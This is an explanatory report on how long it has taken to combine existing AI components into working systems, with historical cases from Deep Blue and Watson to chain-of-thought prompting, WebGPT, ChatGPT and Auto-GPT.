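# How long it takes to combine existing AI components into working systems

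## What counts as a lag between components and a working system?

Many AI systems consist largely of parts that existed before them. A language model, a web browser, a database and some ordinary code may each have been available for months or years before somebody combined them into a system that can plan a trip or repair a program. Integration lag is the time from when the last necessary part becomes available to when the parts work together. It has ranged from days to decades. The length of the lag matters for forecasting because most of a new model's abilities become apparent almost immediately if lags are short, but new abilities may keep appearing for years without a newer model if lags are long.

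The components are of several kinds, and the central one is usually a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model in its glossary as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. It defines an AI system as an "integrated setup" of one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications. The report treats system integration as a separate stage of development, after training and before release.

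### One agent, one task

A language model by itself only takes in and puts out text, so it can write a command to open a file but cannot run it. An agent combines a language model with software that runs the model's commands and returns the results, so that the model can take a series of actions towards a goal. In *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues show that this software can be written in about 60 lines of code.

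Suppose a user asks this agent to fix a "ValueError" in main.py, meaning the program stops because it has received a value it cannot handle. The software sends the model the request and standing instructions on how to write a command. The model replies with a short explanation and one command, such as one to print the contents of main.py. The software extracts the command, runs it in the computer's terminal for at most 30 seconds, and adds any output, including error messages, to a running transcript. It then sends the whole transcript back to the model. With the faulty code now in its input, the model can propose an edit, then a test run, then perhaps a second edit, until it issues the command to exit. If a command hangs, the builder can have the software add the time-out message to the transcript, and the model can issue a different command.

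The terminal is the agent's tool. The 60 lines and the standing instructions are its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and a loop of actions. Here the memory is just the transcript. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the extra software that supplies tools and services. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, call the whole layer a harness, because in practice the software reassembles the scaffold's contents while the agent runs. The distinction doesn't affect timing, so "scaffold" here means the whole layer.

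Gertler and colleagues break a fuller scaffold into eight components and illustrate them with an agent that does research through a web browser. The 60-line agent already has some of the eight in crude form: a loop, a transcript, a tool, and some instructions. It mostly lacks the others. The browser agent must get the user's approval before it signs in to a site or uploads a file. Its scaffold keeps it inside a permitted set of sites, checks that the cited pages support the final claims, retries failed page requests, and can resume from saved notes after an interruption. Most of this is needed before anyone would leave the agent alone with a task, though hardly any of it is needed to show that an agent can work.

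### A system or a bigger model?

If integration means joining parts, we need a way to tell joined parts from a single complex part. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) proposed the term "compound AI system" for one that tackles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated model calls, search tools or other external tools. This definition leaves the boundary vague, because a modern neural network also has many interacting components.

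Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sharpen the definition. A compound AI system is a set of distinct components, at least one of them an AI model, that turns inputs of a specified form into outputs of a specified form to complete a task. Two conditions do the work of separating it from a single model:

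- Every component either takes inputs of a different form from the system's inputs or produces outputs of a different form from the system's outputs.
- Whatever happens to the data outside the models, such as combining or reformatting it, is not something the training routine learned.

A self-driving car, for example, has to detect objects with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Engineers can build a compound system by training a separate network for each sensor and then combining the networks' predictions, or they can train a single model that takes in all the sensor signals together. Both do the same job and one can replace the other, but only the single model does the joining inside one training run.

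The 60-line agent passes the test easily. It takes a request and delivers a repaired file, which neither component could do alone because the model only proposes commands and the terminal only accepts commands. The terminal was also not trained together with the model. A "mixture of experts", a network in which only some sections are active for a given input, is harder to classify, and observers argued over whether GPT-4 was one model or eight. According to Schiestle and Imbrie, the answer depends on how the gate that chooses among the experts was trained. If it was trained in the same run as the experts, the whole is one model. The definition also includes some very simple systems, since a fixed template that rewrites a user's question before it reaches the model counts as a second component.

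The definition is a little narrow for studying lags because it gives less weight to hardware than to data. A robot arm that drops cups is not a working system, even if its networks pass data to one another well. CSET's older, broader term "AI system" includes physical sensors and hardware devices, which matter in robotics. The boundary between a component and a system also moves over time, because developers sometimes train a single model to do what used to take several parts, as DeepMind did when it merged the two networks of its Go program AlphaGo.

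### Where the clock starts and stops

The lag starts when the last necessary component becomes available to the people who could build the system. This date can differ between builders. A model that a company has finished but not released is available only to its own staff, so the lag for the same system can start earlier inside the company than outside it. The lag also includes time when nobody is working on the system. A ten-year lag might be ten years of engineering, or nine years in which nobody thought to try followed by one year of engineering, and these need quite different explanations.

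The lag can end at the first demonstration, when the combined components do the task at least once, or at dependable use, when people rely on the system without redoing or checking everything it does. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a firm wants paper invoices entered into its accounts without a clerk typing them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | The firm buys scanners |
| 2016 | A developer starts research on a model that reads scanned invoices |
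| 2019 | The firm's accounting software gains an interface that other programs can use |
| 1 March 2021 | The developer puts the finished model on sale |
| 15 March 2021 | An engineer shows one invoice going from scanner to accounts |
| 1 December 2021 | Errors fall below 1 invoice in 100; clerks still check every entry |
| 1 September 2022 | Errors fall below 1 in 1,000; clerks stop checking |
| 2026 | Half the firms in the trade use such a system |

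The lag starts on 1 March 2021, when the last component, the model, became available. The lag is 14 days to the first demonstration and 18 months, about forty times as long, to dependable use. If 1 error in 100 is good enough, the lag is nine months. All three figures are correct, so comparing two technologies means little unless both lags end at the same kind of point.

Zaharia and colleagues describe a common pattern in building language-model systems, in which a good model yields a "compelling but frustratingly unreliable first demo" and engineers then work to raise its quality. Reid and colleagues describe this gap in terms of measurement, distinguishing capability, which usually means success under given conditions, from reliability, which means consistent success over repeated trials.

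The two dates can be so far apart because a demonstration needs only one good run, and its makers can choose which run to show. Suppose a system completes its task in 30% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. In ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. For a 90% chance of ten successes in a row, the success rate would have to be about 99%.

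### What the lag leaves out

The lag does not include the time it takes to invent a component. In the example, the five years the developer spent on the model do not count. This is easy to forget when the component and the system come from the same laboratory and are announced together.

Integration lag mostly excludes the time a finished product takes to spread. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from a technical advance to its social effects into four steps. Development runs from models to products, and diffusion runs from individual users learning to use a product to changes in organisations and laws. A review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates the same scheme with a legal example, in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool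 by law firms is diffusion. Integration lag covers the step from the model to the tool. The law firms' delay in adopting the tool is a separate lag with its own causes, such as training, contracts and professional rules.

People can be very slow to adopt a capability even after it has been built into a product. Narayanan and Kapoor report that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, nearly a year after their first release, even though the models were already in the product. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 arrived with an automatic switch that chose the model for the user. Surveys of use can also make adoption look greater than it is. In the lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares a figure of 40% of American adults using generative AI with an estimate that it accounts for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

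Integration is harder to separate from spread when the lag is measured to a dependable system. Some systems become reliable only through use, because the rare situations that break them turn up only in the field. Narayanan describes a feedback loop between adoption and innovation and cites self-driving cars, which took decades. In such cases, the first customers arrive before integration is complete. Measuring to a first demonstration avoids this problem, which is one reason historians of technology find that date easier to use.

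Capability overhang is an amount of unrealized ability or value, whereas a lag is a length of time. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* measures it in practice as the difference between typical users and the heaviest users. Safety researchers generally mean something narrower, the ability that existing components could deliver but that nobody has yet drawn out, and posts such as *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* have prompted arguments about its size. The size of an overhang and the length of a lag don't determine each other, since two weeks of work might release an enormous unused ability and a twenty-year delay might lead to only a slightly better product.

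### Why the dates are hard to fix

Under this definition, a component either exists or does not, but real components first appear in poor versions and then improve. Lieret and colleagues write that their simple design can score up to 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software faults, and that building an agent is easy "especially with more recent language models". Reid and colleagues likewise treat a scaffold as necessary but not sufficient, and credit much of the recent improvement in agents to training aimed at planning and tool use. The lag for coding agents therefore depends on which model counts as the component. It is years if measured from the first language model that could write code, but may be only days if measured from the first model good enough to run the loop well.

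The second way of counting is circular if "good enough" just means "good enough that the system worked". The lag then shrinks towards zero by definition, and every delay becomes a delay in the components. Avoiding this requires fixing the required quality by a measure that does not depend on the finished system, such as the model's score on a separate test, and naming the version that reached it. Even then, the scaffold's own quality makes the end date harder to determine. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. That is one task against six, so the sixfold ratio rests on very few cases, but someone who had tried only the weaker scaffold could easily have concluded that the necessary model did not exist yet.

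People also decide afterwards which components were necessary. Some makers of self-driving cars use lidar and others rely on cameras alone. Whether the lag for self-driving can start before usable lidar units existed depends on whether lidar is necessary. Builders often learn what was missing only by failing without it. Gertler and colleagues describe a team at OpenAI that had agents write a product of around a million lines of code, with none written by hand. Early progress was slower than the team expected because the agents lacked tools and internal structure that the work turned out to need. Anyone dating that lag has to decide whether the missing tools were components, which would delay its start, or part of the integration work. Software that builders write solely to connect the parts is best treated as integration work, because if it counted as a component, the lag could never start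 until the connecting code was finished.

The most serious gap in the record is combinations that never worked, which have a start date but no end date. Suppose engineers try ten combinations of parts. Four work within a year, and six still do not work after ten years. Averaging only the successes gives a lag of under a year, but leaves out most of the attempts. Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored, because only a minimum lag is known for each, and a fair estimate has to include them. This is seldom possible for AI systems, because few people publish the date they gave up. Lags taken from well-known systems will therefore tend to be shorter than the lags builders actually face.

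## How long did earlier AI breakthroughs trail the parts they were built from?

The best-known attempt to work out when the parts of AI breakthroughs first appeared is *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short Edge essay by the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross. For each of six famous results from 1994 to 2015, he asked how many years earlier the key algorithm was published and the key dataset became available.

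| Result | Key algorithm | Age (years) | Key dataset | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats the chess champion Garry Kasparov | NegaScout, a method of searching through moves | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005: Google's Arabic and Chinese to English translation | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens (roughly, words) of web and news text | 0 |
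| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
| 2014: Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| 2015: Google DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |

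The algorithm ages total 109 years and average 18.2, while the dataset ages total 16 years and average 2.7. Wissner-Gross tentatively suggested that a shortage of good data may have held these advances back more than a shortage of ideas. On this view, useful algorithms often go unused for years after publication, until somebody collects the right dataset and tunes them for current hardware. If so, work on datasets might bring breakthroughs about ten times faster than work on algorithms alone.

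In all six rows the dataset arrived after the algorithm, so the two could not be combined until the dataset existed. Counting only these two parts, the integration lag is therefore the age of the dataset, which ranges from zero to six years, rather than eighteen years.

### Was data the missing part?

Builders were not always waiting for the youngest part of their system. Five of the six systems used what Wissner-Gross calls a "variant" of an older algorithm. He dates these algorithms to their original versions, but some of the datasets to their latest versions. Watson's documents were a year old because somebody had updated them the year before, and if IBM had won in 2009, they would probably have been about a year old then too. If we date GoogLeNet's algorithm to its latest version, its age drops from 25 years to zero, because its network design was new in 2014.

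The account by Deep Blue's builders fits the data explanation badly. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) write that the win was "not the result of any one factor". They describe as critical the machine's search capacity, its uneven search (much deeper along some lines of play than others) and its complex evaluation of positions. They list the game database among the other factors that played a role. The database gave small bonuses to moves that grandmasters had often played, which nudged the machine towards accepted openings. The team had been using it since 1991, including when Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996.

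After that defeat the team designed a new chess chip, which recognised over 8,000 features of a position instead of about 6,400. They also raised the number of chips from 216 to 480, and spent most of their time on the new evaluation function. Deep Blue won by 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, when the last part to arrive, the new chip, was less than 15 months old. But a chip designed for a single machine could be counted as integration work, like the code that connects other parts, and then the lag returns to six years.

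The measured delay depends just as much on the choice of end point. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to forecast AI, notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* that winning one match does not make Deep Blue the stronger player overall. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, a program first passed the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, compared with 2851 for Kasparov.

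Watson took longer than its row suggests. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls that his group studied its feasibility at the end of 2006 and concluded that a win should be possible in three to five years, because automated reasoning had advanced, computers were powerful enough, and plenty of partly structured data existed. Watson won in January 2011, after almost four years of work by a team that grew from about a dozen scientists to 25. This is the clearest measurement of lag in the set, because the builders judged the parts sufficient before they started.

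During those four years, the team wrote many competing algorithms because it assumed that no single one would be enough. Each algorithm scored its own reliability, and the system learned how to weight the scores. The term "mixture of experts" leaves out much of this work. More than two years in, Watson still took about two hours to answer a question. *A Hardware & Software Overview* (Dow, 2011) reports that IBM then spread the work over 2,880 processor cores, which cut the time to between three and five seconds. Two hours divided evenly among 2,880 cores is 2.5 seconds, so the parallel version came close to the ideal. Some of the delay came before the project began, when executives spent several years offering it around the company and most people thought it impossible.

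| System | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Game database in use, 1991 | Match win, May 1997 | 6 years |
| Deep Blue | New chip, designed after February 1996 | Match win, May 1997 | Under 15 months |
| Chess programs | Game database in use, 1991 | Top program's rating passes top human's, 2006 | 15 years |
| Watson | Latest update of its documents, 2010 | Quiz win, January 2011 | About 1 year |
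| Watson | Builders judge the parts sufficient, end of 2006 | Quiz win, January 2011 | About 4 years |

Wissner-Gross's comparison leaves out hardware, a serious omission for neural networks. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that researchers had most of the algorithms for deep networks by the end of the 1980s but no suitable hardware to run them on. An ordinary processor fetches data from memory through one narrow channel, which is too slow for the large matrix multiplications in a deep network. Graphics chips, which manufacturers developed for video games and film, do many simple multiplications at once. Researchers began to train networks on them in the 2000s, and *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that they were at least 50 times faster. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) traces a major breakthrough to Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote fast code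 for a deep convolutional network on two gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

So GoogLeNet's 25-year gap includes a long wait for hardware as well as for ImageNet. The dates alone don't show which mattered more. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) tried to separate the causes by fitting a statistical model to over a hundred computer vision systems. They attributed roughly 45% of progress on ImageNet to more computing power, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. The 10% excludes whatever the creation of ImageNet itself contributed, because they measured only progress made after the dataset existed.

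The point at which hardware became good enough is also hard to date. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power, and finds that steady gains required exponential growth in computing power. It gets cheaper gradually until there is enough, and builders usually learn how much they need only when they get a system to work.

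The sample is also a problem, because Wissner-Gross chose six of the most publicised successes. That leaves out datasets that led to nothing famous and promising parts that nobody tried to combine. Without such cases, we can't tell whether a good new dataset usually leads to a breakthrough within six years or did so only in these six.

Wissner-Gross wrote that existing algorithms and hardware might, with the right datasets, let machines pass standardised exams or even the Turing test within a few years. Language models have since passed many such exams, but they used the transformer, a network design that Google published in 2017, and far more computing power.

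This would not trouble Jack Morris, who defends a stronger version of the data thesis in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He thinks some other design would probably have served if nobody had invented the transformer, and he cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a rival design until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data. He ties four breakthroughs to four sources of data: labelled images, web text, human ratings of text, and "verifiers", meaning programs such as calculators and compilers that can check a model's output. Verifiers count against the argument from timing, because compilers existed decades before the reasoning models that learn from them.

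### A champion on a home computer

Software can be the missing part too. Chess offers a fairly direct test, because one can slow a modern program down to the speed of an old computer and see how well it plays. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did this with Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016. The paper limited how many positions the program could examine, then rated it at each speed by having it play thousands of games against slower copies of itself and against older programs.

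Stockfish still played at Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2850, when limited to 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994, runs about 70 million. With the right program, an ordinary home computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before IBM's supercomputer did. The modern program was ahead of what home computers actually achieved by up to ten years or slightly more, which corresponds to a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

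The three-year figure is uncertain because the processor dates could be off by up to two years. The test also gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory, which almost nobody had on a 486. The author estimates that memory and related differences account for about a factor of two, which would not close the larger gap.

AI Impacts uses the term "hardware overhang" for a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Chess in 1994 was a small case of this. An integration lag, strictly speaking, begins only when all the parts exist, and here the last part was a program that nobody had written. But people in 1994 could not have listed that program as a missing part, or known whether it was three years away or thirty. It might also have been very hard to develop on a 486, even though it would have run on one. The Stockfish team tests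 new versions by playing them against old ones, and programmers in 1994 had far less computing power for such games.

The experiment also casts doubt on the idea of a single "last necessary part", since enough hardware could make up for the lack of a better program, and vice versa. Deep Blue reached the same level with simpler software and far more hardware. In its longer searches in 1997, it examined an average of 126 million positions per second, while Stockfish 8 examines about 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995. That is roughly 20,000 times as many, although the two programs count positions somewhat differently.

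The reverse experiment, running an old program on a new computer, was harder. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* pitted Rebel 6, from a series that was among the strongest of its era, against a current Stockfish on the same modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match showed that the gap was enormous but could not measure it. Comparing two versions of Stockfish worked better. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version, while processors in the same price range had become only about 8 times faster. Faster hardware explained between 30% and 50% of the gain in rating and better software explained the rest, at least in very fast games of 30 seconds or less.

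Such shares depend heavily on the performance target chosen, as Erdil and Besiroglu describe for image recognition. If the target is easy, old methods can reach it with more computing power, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If it is hard, old methods might need an absurd amount of computing power, so algorithms seem to explain nearly everything.

### Do other technologies leap ahead after a halt?

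Chess is only one game, with unusually good records, but Jeffrey Heninger looked for unused potential across many technologies in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* He was considering what would happen if governments banned progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips kept improving. When the ban ended, developers could use all the accumulated hardware at once, and capabilities might leap to where they would have been without the ban.

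A precedent would therefore need a clear upward trend, a halt with an outside cause, and then rapid catch-up due to a better input. Heninger looked for one in 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies, several hundred graphs in all, and also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again. He reports finding none.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed, but the record stalled again before it had quite returned to its old trend. Few people put serious money into the sport, and Heninger thinks somebody would have built a jet car sooner if it had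 mattered more.

Optical cables looked even more like catch-up growth on a graph, but Heninger ruled them out because the pause came from the technology itself. Most new generations of cable required one major change, but the fourth required three at once, so it came later and brought a bigger jump. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods as old designs reached their limits and new ones took over. Heninger could not find the cost data he wanted for alcohol after Prohibition, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

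He offers several reasons why catch-up is rare, but calls them speculative. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled people leave a field that has stopped. The input may also stop improving, because much of the demand for it may have come from the halted technology. AI is a major market for graphics chips, for example, whereas fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines.

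Some readers who commented on Heninger's study thought his examples supported the opposite conclusion. Heninger had noted that the cost of building nuclear power plants was falling in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power now hope that lighter rules would cut costs tenfold, while extending the old trend to the present would give a millionfold cut. One commenter replied that engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. With lighter rules, this commenter expected slow growth while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and faster growth afterwards. Heninger answered in general terms that his examples resemble overhang but differ in important ways, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs that look nothing like overhang.

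Another commenter argued that AI's inputs would keep improving during a pause. Chipmakers would make transistors cheaper and design more specialised AI chips, and developers would build better testing environments and standard ways to connect models to robots. All of this would become useful at once when the pause ended. How much the inputs would improve depends on how much of the chip industry's investment relies on frontier AI, and neither side had figures for that. The commenter also proposed the US Navy's growth after the interwar naval treaties as a precedent. Heninger looked into it and found the tonnage data too unreliable to use. He added that a navy's size mostly reflects how much a country chooses to spend on it.

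These findings apply only partly to integration. Heninger asked whether a whole technology catches up after an outside force has stopped it. A ban drives away the people who would combine the parts, whereas in an ordinary integration lag nobody has stopped the work and the engineers are still there. His method also relied on trend lines, and a system that does something for the first time has no earlier trend to return to. The cases he rejected or discounted are in some ways more useful here. The jet car came about five years after private builders could buy the engine, and at least 18 years after the military jets of the Second World War. The delay in the optical cables came from having to get several changes right together.

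### Using the dates in a forecast

Once builders had the parts, the shortest lag in these examples was just over a year at most, and the longest was about six years. Waits for a missing part were often much longer, lasting decades for neural networks. Wissner-Gross's average of 2.7 years would be a poor guide to the next case. Even if his six dataset lags were a random sample, a seventh would have a one in seven chance of being longer than all of them. The real chance is probably higher because he picked only successes.

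Ferrucci's group did better by checking whether each part was good enough, and their estimate of three to five years was right. This is only one case, and we know about it because the project succeeded. A similar exercise for chess in 1994 would have missed the program that could already have won on a home computer. A forecaster who relies on this history should allow for anything from a few months to well over a decade, and narrow that range only with evidence about the particular system.

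## How quickly were language models joined to tools and made into agents?

Builders have usually made the first working version of a language-model system within months of the last component becoming available, and sometimes within days. Making these systems dependable has taken much longer, and several well-known ones may not be dependable yet. The table gives both lags for nine systems, counted from when the necessary model became available.

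| System | Last necessary part | First demonstration | Dependable version | Lag to first demonstration | Lag to dependable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | GPT-3, June 2020 | Users' experiments, July 2020 | January 2022 or September 2024 | About 1 month | 19 months or over 4 years |
| Web research | GPT-3, June 2020 | WebGPT, December 2021 | Research agents, 2025 | 18 months | About 5 years |
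| Chat assistant | GPT-3.5 model, early 2022 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | The same day, for conversation only | Under 11 months | Under 11 months |
| General agent | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Auto-GPT, 30 March 2023 | Never for Auto-GPT; later agents, 2025 | 16 days | About 2 years or more, for later agents |
| Chemistry agent | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Coscientist, 11 April 2023 | Not established | 4 weeks | Open |
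| Coding agent | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Code Interpreter, by July 2023 | February to November 2025 | Up to 4 months | 23 to 32 months |
| Control of a screen | Image input in ChatGPT, September 2023 | By April 2024 | Not established | Up to 7 months | Open |
| Diagnosis | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | MAI-DxO, June 2025 | Not established | About 11 weeks | Open |
| Personal agent | Models of November 2025 | OpenClaw, by February 2026 | Not established | Under 3 months | Open |

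Most of the start dates and first demonstrations are known to within a few weeks from release notes and papers. Every date in the "dependable" column is a judgement, because nobody measured the error rate at which users stopped checking.

### A better question, then a browser

The simplest combination was a model and a better-worded request. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and it failed most simple multiplication problems when asked for the answer directly. In July, some of those developers and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model, got around this by writing a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. Gwern records the discovery in *NN Inner Monologue* and notes that several research groups later rediscovered it. He suggests that the method works because each step the model writes becomes part of the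 input for the next, and the model has no other working memory.

The version that became famous was *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022), which put eight worked examples before each question. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Having the model write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, or give its reasoning after the answer, didn't help much, so the benefit came from working through the steps first. The improvement appeared only at around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which supports treating GPT-3, with 175 billion, as the missing part. However, the paper tested a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, so the doubling does not show how much users could have gained with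 the 2020 model.

Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, treats the gap between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper as a case study in AI risk, because a public model turned out to be much more capable than people had thought. Gwern's history, however, suggests that hobbyists found the technique in about a month and researchers took another year and a half to notice it and test it properly.

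Even then, users had to ask the model for the steps. Schiestle and Imbrie describe how OpenAI trained its o1 model, released in September 2024, to produce them without a special prompt. The technique was therefore dependable by January 2022 with a special prompt and by September 2024 without one.

Web browsing took longer to demonstrate. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) connected GPT-3 to Microsoft's Bing search engine, and wrote that they were combining existing ingredients instead of trying to improve them. At each turn the model received the question, the text of the current page and a short summary of its actions so far. It replied with one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it had enough quotations or ran out of turns, it used the quotations to write an answer.

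GPT-3 could not do this at first because it did not know the format of the commands. OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better. This work probably accounts for much of the 18 months. The best version also wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a separately trained model rated highest. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, its answers were both true and informative 54% of the time. GPT-3 alone did worse with both prompts OpenAI tried.

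OpenAI turned the idea into a product over several months, with an interruption. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*, ChatGPT gained plugins that connected it to outside services in March 2023, and its browsing feature was in beta from May to October. OpenAI withdrew browsing for part of this time because it could get round paywalls, which had little to do with how well the model could search.

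The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in his review of the year, *2025*, that connecting search engines to language models gave "questionable results" until models learned to reason between searches. In the first half of 2025, people began using research agents that searched for 15 minutes or more and then wrote a report. By the end of the year, he found that GPT-5 could answer even his more complex research questions, often in a fraction of that time. By his account, web research became dependable in 2025, about five years after GPT-3 and more than three years after WebGPT.

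### A chat window over existing models

ChatGPT contained less new technology than its reception suggested. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models OpenAI sold to developers were "fundamentally the same technology", with perhaps a small difference in training. According to OpenAI (2022), the company tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022, and used nearly the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions.

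OpenAI added some new training data for ChatGPT. Its trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they ranked alternative replies by quality. ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes, and anyone could use it free on a web page. OpenAI therefore spent part of the lag of under 11 months on further training, which made ChatGPT slightly more than an interface.

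The announcement gives no scores comparing ChatGPT with the same model without the dialogue training. The evidence of improvement is its adoption, which reached 100 million monthly users within about two months. From the first day, people could rely on it to hold a conversation, but OpenAI warned that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", so anyone who wanted facts still had to check them.

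### Auto-GPT: sixteen days to a release

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. The code repository for Auto-GPT dates from two days later, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Its author, Toran Bruce Richards, released the program on 30 March. By mid-April, Auto-GPT and a similar program, BabyAGI, were a few weeks old, and Fortune (2023) listed running a content marketing business among the things such software could do.

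Richards joined GPT-4 to web browsing, file storage, a memory and a loop. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. GPT-4 split the goals into smaller tasks, chose a tool for the first one, read the result and wrote its own next instruction. An early description on PyPI's *Auto-GPT* page calls it an "experimental" program that links the model's "thoughts" together to reach a goal. All of the pieces worked, in the sense that the agent could search the web and save files.

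But Auto-GPT often lost track of what it had already done and repeated the same task, sometimes endlessly. It also evaluated its own output, so an early mistake could spoil everything that followed. Each step required another call to GPT-4, which cost 3 cents or more per 1,000 input tokens whether or not the step succeeded. A 50-step run that sent 6,000 tokens per step would have cost at least $9, not counting the replies.

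In November 2023, *GAIA* (2023) introduced a proper test, with 466 questions that are simple for people but may require browsing, reading files and calculating. People answered 92% correctly. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), a paper about a rival agent, reports that on the private part of the test GPT-4 alone averaged 4% and Auto-GPT running on GPT-4 averaged 5%. These averages match 12 and 15 correct answers out of 300, so the scaffold added about three correct answers.

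The two papers disagree about the easiest questions. *GAIA* calls Auto-GPT disappointing on these compared with GPT-4 alone, but the figures in *MMAC-Copilot* put Auto-GPT ahead, 15% to 10%. Both papers agree that Auto-GPT did worse than GPT-4 alone at the middle level, where a person needs roughly five to ten steps and several tools. Auto-GPT scored 0.6% and GPT-4 alone 1.9%, or about one right answer against three.

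GPT-4 did much better, at nearly 15% overall, when a person chose its plugins for each question. The tools were therefore useful, and part of the problem was in choosing and using them automatically. *GAIA* treats this score as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with better software, since no product chose the plugins by itself. *GAIA* also suggests that Auto-GPT's prompts and settings may have been partly to blame for its results.

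Similar agents had already done well on narrower jobs. In June 2023, *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) reported that an Auto-GPT-style agent using GPT-4 and a fairly simple prompt beat models trained specifically for the same online decision tasks. It did better still when it also received suggestions from one of those models. So the combination could work within three months if the task was well defined and the choice of actions was limited.

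Both the scaffolds and the models changed before general agents became useful. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe how early work concentrated on what information to give the model at each step, which left agents with no built-in way to notice that they had drifted off course or to recover from errors. Later scaffolds added checks, saved states and recovery steps, and developers began training models to plan and use tools.

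Scores were much higher by 2025. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested two newer general scaffolds on GAIA's 165 public questions. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, answered about half of them correctly with either scaffold, and Claude Opus 4 reached 65% with the better one. Auto-GPT's 5% came from different questions, and models may have seen some of the public ones in training, but these factors are unlikely to explain most of a tenfold difference. An agent that gets a third of its answers wrong still needs checking, so an estimated lag of two years is, if anything, too short.

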